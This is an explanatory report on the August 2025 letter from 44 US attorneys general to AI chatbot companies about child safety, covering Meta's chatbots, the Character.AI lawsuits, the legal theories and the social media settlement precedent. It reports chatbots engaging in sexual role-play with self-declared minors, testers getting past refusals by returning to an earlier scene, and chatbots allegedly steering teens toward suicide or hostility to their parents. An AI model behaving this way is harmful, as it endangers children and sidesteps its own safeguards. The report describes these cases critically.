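# The August 2025 letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies on child safety

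## Meta's chatbots and the attorneys general who objected

On 25 August 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and two territories wrote jointly to the leading makers of AI chatbots about child safety. They warned that any company that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it". The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent the letter on their behalf and described it as a notice of their vigilance, with no specific enforcement action attached. Much of the alarm behind the letter concerned Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

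### How attorneys general act against companies

An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state or territory. Some attorneys general also prosecute crimes, but against companies they mostly use consumer protection laws, the state statutes that forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. NAAG calls these laws very broad in scope. An attorney general who believes a company misled parents about a chatbot can therefore bring a case without waiting for the legislature to pass a law on chatbots.

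A case usually begins well before it reaches court. Most offices can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that compels a company to hand over information before anyone has sued it. Many can also require sworn statements and written answers to questions, according to NAAG's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021). Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026) notes that most civil litigants have no comparable powers. The office may then order the company to stop, negotiate a settlement without filing a complaint, or sue. The results can include an injunction (a court order that requires a company to do something or to stop doing it), civil penalties, money returned to consumers and sometimes the loss of a licence. The attorney general represents the state, so a family whose child came to harm would need its own lawyer to sue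 on its own behalf.

Conduct on a national platform affects every state at once, so attorneys general often work together in multistate actions. NAAG traces the modern practice to a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s. The largest example is the 1998 settlement between 46 states and the tobacco industry, which has brought the states more than $200 billion and prohibited tobacco marketing to young people. After a 2017 data breach at Equifax, a consumer credit company, 50 attorneys general obtained a $425 million fund for consumers, $175 million for the states and mandatory changes to the company's security. As of 2021, the states were concluding about 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year.

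The attorneys general coordinate through NAAG, a nonpartisan body that does not decide what they do. Former state lawyers describe its letter process in Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*. The states' own offices draft the text, NAAG collects signatures, and only a bipartisan group of at least 36 attorneys general can use the association's letterhead. Meta's chatbots prompted two letters in 2025. The May letter had 28 signatures, too few for NAAG's letterhead, and went out on South Carolina's. The August letter had 44 and went out through NAAG. Neither was a civil investigative demand, so the companies had no legal duty to answer.

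### The celebrity voices and the May letter

Meta AI, the company's assistant, is built into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta also offers companion chatbots, characters that play a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. They have names, pictures and back stories, and some were made by Meta and many by users. *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users*, by Jeff Horwitz, appeared in The Wall Street Journal on 26 April 2025 and was the first detailed public account of how the chatbots behaved with minors. Meta had paid celebrities, including the wrestler and actor John Cena and the actresses Kristen Bell and Judi Dench, to use their voices. According to people familiar with the deals, it had promised to keep those voices out of sexual conversations.

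After hearing of concerns among Meta's staff, the newspaper held hundreds of test conversations over several months, some through accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta AI, many user-made characters and the chatbot that spoke in Cena's voice went along with sexual role-play when users said they were minors. The chatbots often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past a refusal by asking to return to the earlier scene. Some characters posed as minors and would take part in sexual scenarios with adults.

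A Meta spokesman called this use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who spend hours manipulating it. He had a point about frequency, since deliberate testing shows what a system permits but doesn't measure how many teenagers had such conversations in ordinary use. His suggestion that it takes hours is harder to believe. In an internal note that the newspaper quoted, a Meta employee described tests in which the AI broke its own rules "within a few prompts", even after the user had given an age of 13.

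The reasons for this behavior are less certain because the Wall Street Journal relied largely on unnamed insiders to explain it. They said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset in 2023 that the chatbots were too cautious. Managers then loosened the rules and made an exception to the ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Staff warned that the exception would give minors access to sexual role-play. Late in 2024, after more senior executives had raised the same concern, Zuckerberg agreed to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

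Meta made further changes after seeing the test results but before the article came out. It gave teen accounts a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing, and it sharply cut back explicit talk in the celebrity voices. Adults could still use romantic role-play. In the newspaper's last tests, Meta AI still often allowed such role-play when a user claimed to be underage.

On 27 May Alan Wilson, the attorney general of South Carolina, and the offices of 27 other states wrote to Meta's chief legal officer. They complained that Meta AI reportedly exposed children to sexually explicit content, that Meta had not warned parents, and that adults could use child characters to practise grooming (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Almost all of their evidence was second-hand. Of the letter's 26 footnotes, 22 cite the April article, and the signers mention no tests of their own.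 They also repeated one of the newspaper's weaker claims, that the software had shown awareness of doing wrong because in one test it produced a scene in which police arrest Cena. A language model can generate such a scene from ordinary crime stories, so the scene is poor evidence that the software was aware of doing wrong, and it doesn't show what anybody at Meta knew.

On the main charge the signers were more careful. "If these claims are true," Wilson said in the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads coalition urging Meta to address AI sexual* (2025), Meta was endangering children. That press release also boiled the letter's demands down to three questions:

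- Had Meta intentionally removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play?
- Was any of this still available on its platforms?
- Did Meta plan to halt access to it?

The letter contains six questions, because the signers asked separately about users under 18 and about characters that pose as minors. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025) summarized the letter more narrowly, limiting the question about safeguards to role-play with minors, although the signers had asked about users of any age. In the same statement, Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, attacked a bill before Congress that would have suspended enforcement of state laws on AI products for ten years.

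The signers gave Meta until 10 June to respond. No published reply has come to light, but Meta may have answered privately, as it has answered officials before. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the company about chatbots and young users in 2023, and Markey (2025) cites a reply from one of its vice-presidents that his office has on file.

### Reuters and the chatbot guidelines

By August, Horwitz was writing for Reuters. His reporting on Meta with Engen Tham later won a prize and, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, exposed the company's willingness to subject users, including children, to "scams and AI manipulation". On 14 August, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document entitled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Other outlets reprinted the story, including Global News in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report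 shows* and Dawn in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

The April article had reported how chatbots behaved in tests, while this one reported on Meta's written guidelines. These ran to more than 200 pages and defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. They set the limits of what was tolerable and did not describe ideal answers. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

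Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and could describe a child's attractiveness. It could not describe a child under 13 in terms that indicated sexual desirability. Reuters quoted no such ban for children aged 13 to 17, the only minors Meta allows on its platforms. The rules also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce a false story about a living person if it added a disclaimer.

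The age of eight, which officials soon cited, comes from a single example in the guidelines. They listed as acceptable a reply that praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old in admiring and affectionate words. Eleven days later, the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) described this as approval for "sexualized roleplay with children as young as eight". That phrase combines two findings. Reuters reported that the guidelines permitted flirting and romantic role-play with children, with no age given, and it reported the remark to the eight-year-old. It did not report that Meta had approved role-play with a child of eight.

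Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that the company had removed them, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He conceded that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month, before the report was published, although Markey wrote in September that Meta had changed nothing until the report made the guidelines public. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised. It declined to share the revised version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the old rules.

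Based on the published evidence, the passages look more likely to have been deliberate than a mistake. Several departments had approved the document, and insiders had already described in April a deliberate exception for romantic role-play, made over staff objections. A bad example could still have slipped past reviewers in 200 pages, and nothing published identifies who wrote the lines about children or why.

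The guidelines also raise the question of whether Section 230 protects Meta from liability for what its chatbots say. This US federal law shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others, and social media companies have long relied on it. A chatbot's replies, however, come from the company's own model. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor interviewed by Reuters, also distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. "Legally we don't have the answers yet," she said. The distinction is even less clear for user-made characters, because a user writes the character's description and Meta's model writes everything the character says.

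### What Meta changed for teenagers

After the Reuters report, Meta changed how it trained its chatbots so they would avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm. It also blocked teenagers' access to sexualized characters and limited them to characters focused on education and creativity (The Decoder, 2025). A spokeswoman, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes". On 8 September, Markey asked Meta to go further and keep everyone under 18 away from its chatbots until it could show that they were safe, a request he had first made in 2023.

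On 17 October, two Meta executives set out the company's longer-term plan in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to block particular AI characters, switch off one-on-one chats with all of them, and see the topics their children discussed with the AI. Meta's AI assistant would remain available whatever parents chose, with answers modelled on what a film for viewers aged 13 and over might contain. Meta would also use age-prediction software to find teenagers who had registered as adults and place them under the same limits.

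On 23 January 2026, Meta updated its October post to announce that it was temporarily pausing teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version with the parental controls included. It gave no date for the characters' return. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta disclosed the pause quietly, days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that its platform had put children at risk of sexual exploitation. According to Meta's post, the pause was still in force in July 2026, and it is unclear whether teenagers have since got the new characters.

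Most of the later changes concern the assistant, which teenagers never lost access to. In April 2026 Meta began showing parents the topics their children raised with the AI in its main apps. In July the company said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, 2026, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that the topic view reached the separate Meta AI app on 5 October. Parents who turn on supervision can see the past week's topics but not the conversations, and can choose a stricter content setting. In November Meta expanded its use of age detection on Instagram, Facebook and Threads (Holt, 2026, *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*).

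Meta announced all of these as its own product decisions, so it can also withdraw them. In August 2026 it accepted binding terms from the states, subject to a judge's approval, but in a case about social media. ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026) lists terms on matters such as time limits, notifications and feeds, and none mentions chatbots.

Meta's changes address the complaints of May 2025 unevenly. Teenagers now face much tighter limits, at least where Meta knows or guesses their age, and parents have tools and information they lacked before. The third complaint was about adults who use characters posing as minors to rehearse grooming children. Stone said in August 2025 that Meta's policies prohibit sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement was inconsistent. The measures Meta has announced since then are aimed at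 teenagers and their parents.

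## What the letter said and who signed it

Unlike the May letter to Meta, the August letter contains no questions. It has only two footnotes and moves from praise to a warning in well under 1,000 words. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published the full text with the names of all 44 signatories.

### From Meta to the whole industry

The signatories begin by telling each chief executive of their "resolve to use every facet of our authority" to protect children from "predatory artificial intelligence products". In a few friendlier lines, they add that the companies' inventions promise enormous prosperity and that "we need you to succeed", though not at the expense of children.

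Meta is the letter's main example. Drawing on the Reuters report about Meta's chatbot guidelines, the signatories call themselves "uniformly revolted" by the company's apparent disregard for children. They repeat the claim about romantic role-play with children "as young as eight", which merges two separate findings in that report. In a footnote, they set aside Reuters' other findings, on false and demeaning content, but say that many signatories will take those up too.

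The attorneys general then extend the charge to the other companies. Citing the May letter and two private lawsuits, they write that chatbot companies have repeatedly shown "inability or apathy toward basic obligations to protect children". They also mention signs of "broader structural and systemic harms", but cite no study or figure to support this. This is the least supported part of the letter. Google and Character.AI are the only companies besides Meta that it connects with any incident, so ten of the 13 addressees received a warning with no allegation about their own products.

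The signatories compare AI with social media twice, and the second time they concede that social media harmed children "in part because government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough". They accept that AI developers are working things out as they go, and they treat Meta's guidelines as a case where a company had a choice and "got it wrong". They also appeal to the companies' judgment, asking them to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator". They describe "Don't hurt kids" as "an easy bright line".

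The line the attorneys general draw is less clear than they suggest. It rules out a chatbot that flirts with an eight-year-old, but it leaves open whether a 16-year-old may use a companion chatbot and how an assistant should respond when a teenager brings up suicide. The letter's most specific rule is that "young children" should not have intimate entanglements with flirty chatbots, and the signatories never say what age they mean.

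The letter cites no statute, sets no deadline and asks for no particular safeguard, such as age checks or parental controls. Some signatories' statements make it sound firmer. The Tennessee Attorney General announced that the coalition was demanding "guardrails against sexualizing children", a phrase that is not in the letter. Kris Mayes of Arizona said she was demanding "immediate and effective safeguards", according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. Nobody has publicly explained why the text is so general, but one likely reason is that 44 offices, each with its own laws, had to agree on it.

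### The two lawsuits

Both lawsuits concern Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and both named its maker, Character Technologies, and Google as defendants. The signatories describe one as "a recent lawsuit against Google" over a sexualized chatbot that allegedly steered a teenager toward suicide. They write that in the other, a Character.AI chatbot allegedly "intimated" that a teenager should kill his parents. Readers could easily conclude from this wording that two companies had each built a dangerous chatbot, and *Child safety*, from the German outlet heise, attributed the first one to Google.

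Megan Garcia filed the first case in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using the app in April 2023, at 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. According to her complaint, he withdrew from his family as he grew dependent on characters from Game of Thrones, some of which had sexual exchanges with him. Just before his death, one of them urged him to "come home". Those last messages do not mention suicide openly, but others described in the complaint do. The app was rated suitable for children of 12 until August 2024.

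Two Texas families brought the second case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), that December. One of the children was a 17-year-old whose parents had limited his screen time. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), a chatbot told him it was not surprised to read of children killing their parents after years of abuse, and added, "I just have no hope for your parents". The complaint calls this encouragement to murder, but the signatories' word, "intimated", is closer to what the chatbot wrote. The complaint, which the attorneys general later cited, opens with a quotation from an earlier NAAG letter about AI and children.

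Google was indirectly involved. According to Garcia's complaint, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it in 2021 because of safety and fairness concerns. They left and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the computing services that ran the app, and in August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the start-up's model and rehire both founders. Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app.

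### The ruling on speech

Three months before the letter, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss Garcia's case. Their main argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. If courts generally accepted that argument, it would also hinder the attorneys general, because the First Amendment limits what states can punish.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida first accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The company then had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, so it compared the chatbot with video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection. Conway asked how a chatbot resembles them. A video game communicates ideas through characters, plot and dialogue, but the defendants had not explained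 why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot) are speech. She also drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a decision left to an AI tool still expresses a human choice.

She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She left the question open and let the case continue. Courthouse News overstated this by reporting it as a finding that language models are not speech.

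In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman attacked the court's reasoning. He wrote that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the court should have asked who was speaking. He has a point, because a company can clearly have speech rights in text its software produces. But he also thought the defendants had given up some of their best arguments by relying on the rights of listeners, in a case where the listener was a boy allegedly addicted to what he received. FIRE, a free-speech group, also filed a brief against the ruling.

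No higher court ruled on the matter. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas on undisclosed terms, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The claims the signatories cited therefore never went before a jury. Character.AI had meanwhile stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats, and its maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

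### Three legal claims

The letter's boldest legal claim is that AI assistants were engaging in conduct that "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws". The signatories name no offence, and Garcia's case suggests they were right to write "appears". To support a civil negligence claim, she relied on a Florida statute that makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity live over the internet with reason to believe that a child under 16 is watching. Conway let that claim proceed, but only because neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity. Goldman doubted that a text conversation could count, and asked how the companies could have had the required intent.

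A prosecutor would face the same difficulties and a higher standard of proof. Meta's guidelines might help prove intent, because staff had approved them in writing. When he announced the letter, Skrmetti said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is another matter for a company's leaders to adopt guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". Still, it is not obvious that the romantic talk the guidelines permitted would by itself break any particular state's criminal law.

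The claim that companies have a legal obligation to children "as consumers" is much safer, since attorneys general enforce consumer protection law. The signatories base the obligation on companies benefiting from children's engagement, but an attorney general must also identify an unfair or deceptive practice. Garcia alleged such a practice under Florida's consumer protection law, saying that characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed them. Conway found this enough for the claim to proceed. Goldman replied that such lines are part of the fiction, not marketing. At least eight states relied on consumer protection laws when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

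The signatories also wrote that unlawful conduct "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". This is broadly right for civil liability, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if nobody at the company intended harm. Conway allowed Garcia to treat the app as a defective product where her complaint concerned its design, such as the absence of age checks, but not where it concerned ideas or expression. Goldman considers that line illusory, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app does. The principle is weaker in criminal law. A human who writes the same words to a child may have a criminal intent that software lacks, so a prosecutor would have to find that intent in the people who built the system or approved its rules.

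### What "knowingly" adds

The letter ends with the warning "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Taken literally, this covers fewer companies than the law does. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the maker knew of the defect. Conway listed the elements of a claim under Florida's consumer protection law as a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damages, and knowledge is not among them. A careless company could therefore lose in court without having knowingly harmed anyone. The signatories kept the power to sue such a company, and a few lines earlier they warned, without mentioning knowledge, that "you will be held accountable for your decisions".

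Some cases do depend on what a company knew. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required her to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and was not just reckless. Judge Conway found the accusation plausible because Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its models. Goldman objected that Google or Character Technologies might have dealt with those concerns afterwards, a possibility the judge could not consider so early in the case.

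This may explain why the signatories spend so much of a short letter telling the companies what they already know. They write that the companies are "well aware" of how strongly interactive technology affects developing brains and have immediate access to data about their users. A recipient would find it harder to argue later that nobody had raised the risk, but the letter would be modest evidence. It shows that a company received a general warning, whereas internal test results or complaints from parents could show that it knew about a fault in its own chatbot.

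### The signatories

Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, both Republicans, co-sponsored the letter with two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. The attorneys general of 38 other states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands also signed, so the 44 signatories represented 42 states and two territories. Tennessee and Illinois incorrectly wrote "44 States" in their press release headlines. MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025) correctly put the number of states above 40.

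| | Republican attorney general | Democratic attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsors | South Carolina, Tennessee | Illinois, North Carolina |
| Other states that signed | Alaska, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Utah, Virginia, West Virginia, Wyoming | Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Nevada, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont, Washington |
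| States that did not sign | Alabama, Kansas, Montana, Texas | Maryland, Michigan, Oregon, Wisconsin |

Excluding the two territories, 24 Republicans and 18 Democrats signed, almost exactly matching the parties' shares of the 50 state offices at the time. The co-sponsors stressed different things. Illinois Attorney General Raoul linked chatbots to a mental health crisis that he blamed partly on addictive social media in his office's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). South Carolina Attorney General Wilson warned of chatbots that "undermine families" in his office's *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads 44 AGs* (2025).

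None of the eight states that did not sign appears to have given a reason. Their absence is weak evidence that they disagreed, since six of them later joined other states in acting against AI companies. Kansas and Montana were among the states that sued OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Kansas, Maryland, Michigan, Oregon and Wisconsin joined an effort to protect users' data in Character.AI's bankruptcy, as Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

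### The companies and their replies

The letter has 13 addressees: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies, Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. They range from companies that sell general assistants to small makers of companion chatbots. Luka makes Replika, so the 13 names represent 12 separate businesses, although the letter gives Luka and Replika different street addresses.

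Press counts of the companies vary for other reasons too. 404 Media reported 11 because it left out Microsoft and Nomi AI. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* gave the number as 12 but named all 13. The Illinois and South Carolina press releases each listed 12, omitting Character Technologies, the company whose chatbots were central to both lawsuits.

The attorneys general did not ask the companies to reply, and Replika is the only recipient known to have answered publicly. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company shared the attorneys general's commitment and considered the conduct they described "indefensible on any AI platform". The spokesperson also said Replika was "exclusively for adults aged 18 and over" and used content filters and age checks at sign-up. Replika thus accepted the complaint but implied that it didn't apply to its own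 product. How far that is true depends on how well the age checks work, and the company gave no figures on this. Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media, and neither Meta nor Google responded to The Daily Signal, which covered the letter in *If You Harm Kids, You Will Answer*. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT at about the same time, but in a statement about a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

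## The social media precedent

The attorneys general base their warning to AI companies largely on a comparison with social media. "We've been down this road before," they write in the text published by the National Association of Attorneys General. They say that Big Tech ignored warnings and marketed a new technology to everyone, and that while most people use it well, some, especially children, "fall victim to dangers known to the platforms". They also concede that government watchdogs acted too slowly.

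This argument makes four separate claims:

- Social media platforms caused significant harm to children.
- Slow regulators were part of the reason.
- The potential harms of AI "dwarf the impact of social media".
- Regulators should therefore act sooner this time.

### Five years from letter to settlement

The states' joint action over children and social media also began with a letter from 44 attorneys general. In May 2021, they urged Facebook (now Meta) to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Facebook paused the project that September, after The Wall Street Journal published the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls.

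| Date | Step | Time since the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 44 attorneys general oppose an Instagram for children | |
| November 2021 | States open a joint investigation of Instagram | 6 months |
| October 2023 | States sue Meta in federal and state courts | 2 years 5 months |
| March 2026 | New Mexico wins its separate trial | 4 years 10 months |
| 18 August 2026 | Federal trial opens in Oakland, California | 5 years 3 months |
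| 26 August 2026 | Meta settles | 5 years 3 months |

In 2023, 29 states sued Meta together in federal court, and Education Week (2026) counts nine more attorneys general who sued in their own states. They accused Meta of designing features to addict children, hiding the dangers from the public and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. New Mexico brought a separate case in December 2023, focused on the sexual exploitation of children. A jury there found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million.

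The Oakland trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the others. It involved California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Jurors had heard from two Meta whistleblowers and the states' psychology expert, the Daily Journal reported, and Instagram's chief executive, Adam Mosseri, had just begun to testify when the two sides settled.

The states therefore took four years and nine months to get from their investigation to a remedy, including almost three years after they sued. The settlement also resolved, after about a decade, claims that Facebook had shared users' data with outsiders such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, before the 2016 election.

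The attorneys general sent their first joint letter about Instagram more than ten years after its release, the longest delay in their response to the app. They sent their August 2025 letter to AI companies less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, so by that measure they were moving faster on AI.

### What Meta agreed to

Published totals for the settlement differ because some include Texas, which settled separately. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth about $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion. Texas gets more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

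Meta will pay the $18 billion over ten years. The total is about 9% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, so the average yearly payment is less than 1% of that revenue. Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that the four states at trial had been seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties.

Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, report that Meta will release about $5.3 billion, almost a third of the settlement, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and together pay a matching sum. Some of the limits on teenagers would also become stricter if competitors agreed to comparable terms. Minnesota and Colorado include Snapchat among those competitors.

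| Limit for users under 18 | Meta acting alone | If competitors adopt comparable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook, for five years | One hour on each platform, for ten years |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., for ten years |

A parent can lift the time limit, which Minnesota and Colorado call a "hard cap". The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes it more accurately as a default. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers can choose a feed without algorithmic personalization. Meta must answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours.

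The terms also require Meta to do more to detect users under 18 and to remove children under 13. An independent auditor will examine how well the measures work and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. An injunction forbids Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features.

The agreement needed court approval, which it received the day the states announced it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers about its details, including possible ways around the parental controls. She then found it "fair, reasonable, and equitable", according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

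New Mexico stayed out of the deal because it had already won its own case. Florida had helped lead the 2021 investigation, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, thought the deal was too lenient and called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm.

The announced terms do not cover AI chatbots, which Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). The judgment leaves the states free to pursue certain other investigations of Meta, which Colorado identified in a letter the day before. That letter is not attached to the judgment, so it is unclear whether any of those investigations concerns chatbots (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*).

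### Critics of the settlement

Some critics think the states got too little. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, welcomed the agreement but objected that it "allows Meta to define harm". He compared the time limit to allowing a child two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. The privacy group EPIC wanted more done about the data practices behind the harm (*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, argued that only Congress could make such protections permanent and extend them to every platform.

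Others think the states got concessions they should not have. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, describes a concern that some of the concessions would be unconstitutional if imposed by a law or court order. In the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026), Weiser presented much the same fact as a strength, calling the relief "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". Both can be right, because a company can agree to limits that a state could not force on it. But then the states cannot assume that they could win the same limits from a company that refuses to settle.

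Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes the payments tied to competitors as a bounty that a company pays state officials to impose rules on its rivals, and says she has found no precedent. A month later TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama. The state received $116.2 million at once and will get another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

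In its defence, Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who reach a limit on one app simply move to another. This is a good reason to want common rules, but it doesn't explain why state treasuries should gain when competitors accept them. An attorney general with billions of dollars at stake has a reason to press for Meta's terms even if other terms would suit YouTube or TikTok better.

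The states' case for settling is stronger on speed. Meta must make its changes within months, whereas a verdict could have led to years of appeals. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the agreement imperfect but said it contained many of the protections the group had sought.

### How much harm social media does

Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the Oakland jury never decided whether the company's platforms had harmed teenagers. Researchers disagree about how much harm social media does.

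In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned in *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* that adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media faced double the risk of poor mental health. This link is hard to interpret because unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, provides stronger evidence of causation. It uses Facebook's staggered early rollout across American colleges and finds that students' mental health worsened after the site arrived. But the study covered college students using a much simpler product, before smartphones were common.

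Other researchers find little effect on average. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023). They concluded that the studies did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though they saw ways it could both hurt and help individuals.

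A small average effect can still hide serious harm to a minority, as Meta's own research suggested. In one internal finding that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This was self-reported and did not measure Instagram's effect, but it gave Meta a reason to look further.

The signatories' claim is therefore reasonable if it means that social media seriously harmed some children, but much less certain if it means that social media caused the wider decline in teenagers' mental health. The attorneys general did not need to settle that question to bring a case, because they could argue under consumer protection law that Meta misled parents about risks it knew of.

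### Why action took so long

The attorneys general were right to accept some of the blame for the delay, though they were not its only cause. They already had consumer protection laws and the power to demand documents, and could have used them years before a newspaper published Meta's research.

If the states' allegations are true, Meta hid what it knew, which made the problem harder to see. Section 230 also gave the company some protection, and in 2024 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that it limited some of the states' claims, although she let the case continue. New state laws faced First Amendment challenges. Arkansas, for example, passed a law in 2023 that required age checks on social media, but a federal judge blocked it before it took effect and struck it down in 2025.

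Congress did little to fill the gap. The main federal law on children's online privacy dates from 1998 and protects only those under 13. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

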